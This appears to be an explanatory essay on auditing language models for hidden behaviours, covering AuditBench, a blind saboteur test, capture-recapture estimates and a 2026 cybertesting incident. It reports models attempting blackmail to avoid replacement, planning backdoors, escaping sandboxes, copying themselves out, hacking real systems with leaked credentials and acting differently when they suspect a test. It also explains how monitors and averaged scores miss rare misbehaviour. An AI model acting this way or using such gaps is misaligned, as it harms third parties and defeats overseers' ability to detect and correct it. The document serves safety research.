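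Reviewers need a rule for which behaviours count, because an auditor could otherwise report trivial habits, such as frequent use of bullet points. AuditBench's definition would suffice, since it requires the behaviour to be reproducible and to matter in use. The agents must also record the trigger, quotations from the model, and similar prompts that did not produce the behaviour, so a reviewer would know what to test.

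Checking only the guesses that failed to match would be a mistake because, as with the chlamydia retests, it could raise a score but never lower it. Some guesses that match the planted behaviour may be lucky, with no evidence behind them. Checking a random sample of all guesses from both auditors would be fairer. Reviewers would need to sample anyway, because a single AuditBench configuration can produce almost 9,000 guesses at ten per attempt.

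### Searching AuditBench for unplanted behaviours

The example assumes that the models have many real behaviours nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove existing quirks from the Llama model they started with, and they acknowledge that this complicates the criteria for success. They also looked for unintended behaviours by having a language model read 11,060 transcripts of the agents' investigations and flag any that seemed to reveal something other than the planted behaviour.

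One reproducible finding was that some models did not stop at the end of their reply and went on to write a made-up message from the user. This happened in 20.3% of the sampled transcripts, almost all from models that had gone through one form of training. The cause was a bug in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of examples had a user's message in place of the model's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and ran all the experiments again. In a test of the worst-affected model, the rate fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false alarms.

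Sheshadri and colleagues reported about 37% for the default agent in a March 2026 blog post and 35.5% in the revised paper.

An agent that reported the made-up messages would have found a real defect that its examiners had missed, but it would have received no credit. The instructions even tell agents to ignore formatting artefacts.

When the researchers tried to reproduce the other flagged behaviours in about 17,000 new responses, the behaviours appeared less than 1% of the time. This suggests that few of the agents' unmatched guesses were real. The result matters for the comparison with Petri because Petri's summaries led the agent to test ideas, such as self-preservation, that the default agent almost never raised. The Petri agent trailed by 41 successes in 896 attempts, so it would need only one more confirmed unplanted find than the default agent in about every 21 attempts to catch up.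 The failed reproductions make that less likely, although a behaviour that appears only in a long, elaborate scenario could easily fail to appear in a simpler retest.

The search also covers only behaviours that the agents happened to provoke. Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger auditor might find more.

The retraining seems to have had further side effects. Compared with the original Llama, three of the new models sometimes invented facts about themselves, wandered off topic or produced inappropriate content. The researchers consider this normal for models trained on a narrow task, and they acknowledge that their checks can't rule out subtler behaviours. Such side effects probably don't make the present ranking of tools badly wrong, but the evidence doesn't cover auditors much better than the current ones.

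### Planted behaviours compared with natural ones

Despite these gaps, planting a behaviour allows comparisons that would otherwise be impossible. The default agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts on a model that argued against AI regulation, and in 8 of 16 when it had a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model. The model and the correct answer were the same in both sets of attempts, so the tool very probably caused the improvement. Marks argues that such success rates could give auditing research a shared measure of progress.

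In comments on Marks's essay, Richard Ngo objected that a bad measure is worse than none, because researchers would improve their scores instead of their understanding. Ryan Greenblatt worried mainly that test models would differ too much from the dangerous ones, particularly because current models are bad at keeping secrets. Marks agreed that bad measures do harm but thought this one could become good with better and more varied test models. Such models take a lot of work to build. Marks estimated that the one for the reward-model game took 8 to 12 months of full-time work.

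The results so far support the call for variety. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest of the four kinds of model and 22.2% for the hardest, although all four had the same 14 behaviours. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similar variation among medical models with planted biases. The more readily a model put its bias into words, the more often an auditing agent found it using only questions (a correlation of 0.79). Altering the model's internal activity helped the agent find race biases but made it worse at finding age biases.

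A planted behaviour can also be easier to find than a natural one because the training that creates it is narrow. This training may leave unusual content in the model's internal activity that is unrelated to the conversation. If a model has a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the prompt.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools for reading a model's internal activity, using behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30. Another model had to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of the three tools than it did by reading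 the conversation alone, although tools of these kinds had helped in games with planted behaviours.

The reason may be that natural behaviours often depend on something ordinary in the prompt, so nothing inside the model looks out of place. The tools usually showed both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that the feature caused the behaviour. The task also differed from the games, where the aim is to find a hidden behaviour, because here the behaviour was known and the aim was to find its cause. The result doesn't prove that the tools would fail to uncover a natural hidden behaviour, but success with planted ones isn't enough to show that they would work.

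Marks warned in 2025 that researchers might develop methods that work only on models with planted behaviours. The essay proposes also testing auditors on released models, using problems discovered after release as the correct answers.

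## Audits of models whose hidden behaviours nobody has listed

When a company audits an ordinary model before release, nobody has planted behaviours for the auditors to find, so they can't measure their recall. They can report which behaviours they found, how often each occurred and how the model compares with earlier ones. Anthropic considers working out what an audit missed one of the two main challenges of such work, along with the human time it takes.

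### What two audits reported

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic audited it with the same agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in test models. One behaviour it found, which Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" state, is something evaluators would have been unlikely to list in advance. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Bowman and Fish opens by describing how two copies of Claude talk to each other and, after enough turns, settle into something that sounds like Buddhism or Eastern mysticism.

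Anthropic reported the other findings in the Claude 4 system card, which describes the models' tests. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and learned from emails that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing Claude's values. On hidden goals, Anthropic reported only that the auditors found no evidence of coherent ones.

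Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a much larger audit. It produced tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts. Experts spent over a hundred hours on the audit and read hundreds or thousands of transcripts themselves. They judged Mythos 5 about as well behaved as Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8, and sometimes probed the limits of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). It rarely did anything concerning on its own initiative.

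The number of hours and transcripts measures the auditors' effort but not how much they missed, because more runs of the same scenarios can't reveal a behaviour that those scenarios never provoke.

### Confirming a finding

An unlisted behaviour has no reference answer to match, so auditors first try to reproduce it. When auditors pushed Claude Opus 4 to state its goals, it usually named harmless ones but occasionally named others, which Anthropic attributed to one-off inventions. Most of the unplanned behaviours that a language model flagged in AuditBench also did not reappear.

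Failing to reproduce a rare behaviour is weak evidence that the model lacks it, though. If the behaviour appears in 1% of responses, auditors who sample 100 new responses have a 37% chance of missing it, and they need about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%.

Auditors measure how often a behaviour occurs by writing a test for it. Another of Anthropic's agents designs and runs such tests automatically. In 88% of its attempts, the test distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

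Comparing the result with a baseline model shows whether the behaviour is new or has become more common. Earlier Claude models also attempted blackmail in a noticeable fraction of runs, but Claude Opus 4 did so more often. The comparison covers only the scenarios run on both models, and it depends on which earlier model the auditors choose.

People also need to read the transcripts, partly because the auditing agent makes mistakes. Anthropic's staff spent at least 20 hours reading transcripts of Claude Opus 4. In many of the conversations where the model remarked that the situation seemed fictional, the auditing agent, which was playing the human, had just done something implausible or admitted an error. Counting these remarks would not have shown why the model made them.

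### A blind test with three open saboteurs

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's audit would detect a model that sabotaged the company without trying to hide it. They began with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. To make a saboteur, they told this model to sabotage that work, collected its replies, removed the instructions and its private planning, and trained a copy on what remained.

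One saboteur was trained on blatant examples of sabotage, such as deleting files. The other two were trained on replies that the model had written under instructions to be subtle, and one of those two saboteurs was also trained on invented documents explaining why Claude had turned against Anthropic. The two ordinary models were the starting model and a copy trained on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

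Anthropic's internal version of Petri audited all five models with the settings of a real pre-release audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for both ordinary models.

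Working alone, the agent exposed only the blatant saboteur. For the other two, neither its overall report nor its average scores indicated sabotage, although its notes on individual transcripts almost always did. That evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of transcripts. If ten of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.04, which is easy to miss when the model also behaves erratically in many other transcripts. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

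All five models, including the ordinary ones, misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say that the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the ordinary models had behaved as well as released ones. The test therefore somewhat understates how well the agent would do in practice, but it also shows that averages are a poor way to detect rare behaviour.

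Bowman found explicit sabotage by all three saboteurs, so he wasn't guessing, but three are too few to give a detection rate. An auditor who catches such models 37% of the time would still catch all three in about one test in twenty. Unlike an auditor of an ordinary model, Bowman also knew that he was looking for sabotage. He still missed some evidence. When given the opening "The next time I'm deployed", one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

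The sabotaging models had not been trained in concealment, and they also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made the sabotage easier to find. A model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. No single transcript would prove sabotage, so auditors would have to compare the model's average performance with what it should be able to do. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their agents make this comparison effectively.

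### Estimating what nobody found

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two auditors:

- Estimated total = (found by the first auditor × found by the second) / found by both

Suppose one auditor finds 20 behaviours, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's list. If they work independently, the second should have found about half of all the behaviours, so the estimated total is 30. Together they found 25, which leaves an estimated 5 unseen. Chance alone could easily change the estimated total by three or four.

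The estimate depends heavily on the overlap:

| Found by both | Different behaviours found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 8 | 27 | 37.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 12 | 23 | 25 | 2 |
| 15 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Auditors with similar methods tend to find the same things, which raises the overlap and lowers the estimate. Suppose the model has 60 behaviours, 30 that short test conversations can bring out and 30 that appear only after hours of work. If both auditors use short conversations, one might find 20 behaviours and the other 15, with 10 in common. The formula then gives 30, which is the correct total for behaviours that short conversations can bring out. But it implies that only 5 behaviours remain unseen, when 35 do. The leave-out-uniques test has the same problem when all the pooled systems work alike.

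Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the 1990s to estimate how many defects a group of inspectors missed. Its estimates have tended to be too low, particularly with few inspectors. Researchers have also used it to judge whether a literature search is complete. The earlier estimate that otto-SR and the Cochrane reviewers both missed about four eligible studies comes from the same calculation. The estimated total is 114 × 64 / 60, or about 122, and they had found 118 between them.

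The method seems to have been used little, if at all, in audits of language models, but one published pair of searches allows a rough attempt. Anthropic looked for tests in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. A later search, which started from about 481 million, found the same three and one more. The formula estimates a total of 3 × 4 / 3, or 4, incidents, which would leave none to find. This is too optimistic. The numbers are tiny, and both searches used AI to pick out suspicious transcripts. Both also looked for signs of internet access, so they would have missed other kinds of misbehaviour.

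Outside testers could provide a more independent second list. Before the release of Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested an early version and found so much deception that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic writes that these findings largely mirrored its own. Both organisations were looking for deception and sabotage, so the large overlap suggests at most that few behaviours of those kinds remained undiscovered. It provides little evidence about other kinds of behaviour.

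### When two findings are one behaviour

Capture-recapture also assumes that behaviours can be counted as separate units. In the example with 10 shared behaviours, suppose that four pairs of findings could each be one behaviour or two, and that the reviewers have merged two of the pairs. With the same findings, merging all four pairs would raise the overlap to 12 and lower the estimate of unseen behaviours to 2, while merging none would raise the estimate to 10.5.

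The Claude 4 system card describes behaviours that a reviewer could count as one or as half a dozen. Once Claude Opus 4 believed that it had begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. The card lists this as a separate finding but explains it as excessive deference to the user, in this case an earlier copy of the model, and relates it to the model's readiness to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic thinks this readiness also explains most of what Apollo found, including attempts to write self-spreading programs and forge legal documents.

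Auditors can easily split one behaviour into several. Anthropic looked through Mythos 5's training for biased reasoning, meaning arguments that bend the evidence or the rules to justify a convenient action, and sorted what it found into eight forms. In the most common form, which made up 42.1% of the flagged cases, the model reasoned that the tests would not check what it was doing.

Reviewers could set the rule for merging before they see the lists, then report the estimate under both a strict and a loose version of the rule. If the two estimates are far apart, the count isn't very reliable.

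### What came out about Mythos 5 after its release

On 30 July 2026, seven weeks after the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests asked the models to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database.

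A few days later the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research body, reported similar behaviour in one of its own tests, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to UK AISI, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs across several models, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, which means the other models did so in one of their 79.

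The pre-release audit caught this kind of behaviour but not its severity. The system card mentions both recklessness and probing of sandboxes, and Anthropic found no sign in its own incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic accepts that the audit gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and explains that none of the tests had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was simulated or real.

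Anthropic then built such tests and ran them on several models:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, impossible hacking task | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape, other coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The system card had called Mythos 5 comparable to Opus 4.8, but Mythos 5 did serious harm twice as often on the hacking task. On escape attempts, it did worse than Opus 4.8 but better than Sonnet 4.6, so the comparison depends heavily on the baseline. The percentages don't predict how often misbehaviour would happen in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke it. Anthropic also has reservations about the exact order of the models.

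Anthropic's earlier tests had picked up a small warning sign. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting legitimate limits. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic released that version because staff found it more useful. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

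This isn't a clean comparison of what auditors and the public can find. The incidents came to light after the release, but Anthropic's own incidents happened in the kind of tests it runs before releases. Some of the evidence may already have been in its records when it published the system card.

### Models that suspect a test

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it was attacking was simulated. Anthropic first took this as a sincere mistake. Its researchers then altered the evidence at points in the transcript and reran the model from there. Stronger evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable.

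A model's remarks about testing are therefore weak evidence of why it acts as it does, and they can also mislead the reviewer. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself a language model, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged about 50% when the researchers hid Mythos 5's reasoning and showed mainly the actions and their results.

Counting such remarks also misses suspicions that a model doesn't write down. In 2025 a classifier flagged only 5 of 414 audit transcripts of Claude Opus 4, and 18 of Claude Sonnet 4, for signs that the model recognised the artificial setting. Auditors now also examine the model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes such a result for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, where treating the situation as a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of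 audit transcripts. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema complains that the system card contains little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 infers without being told that it is in such a benchmark, an audit will find too little. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

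Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI. All six models they studied behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned the benchmark's purpose as well as its existence.

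Auditors can't use a fixed adjustment to correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because the direction of the effect depends on what the model thinks they are looking for. Adding a second auditor doesn't help if the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Both auditors then miss the same behaviours, and the capture-recapture estimate leaves them out.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. Auditors depend on some of the same evidence as monitors, particularly a model's written reasoning.

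In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against discounting harmful behaviour on the grounds that the model believed nobody real was involved. In simulated versions of the UK incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.
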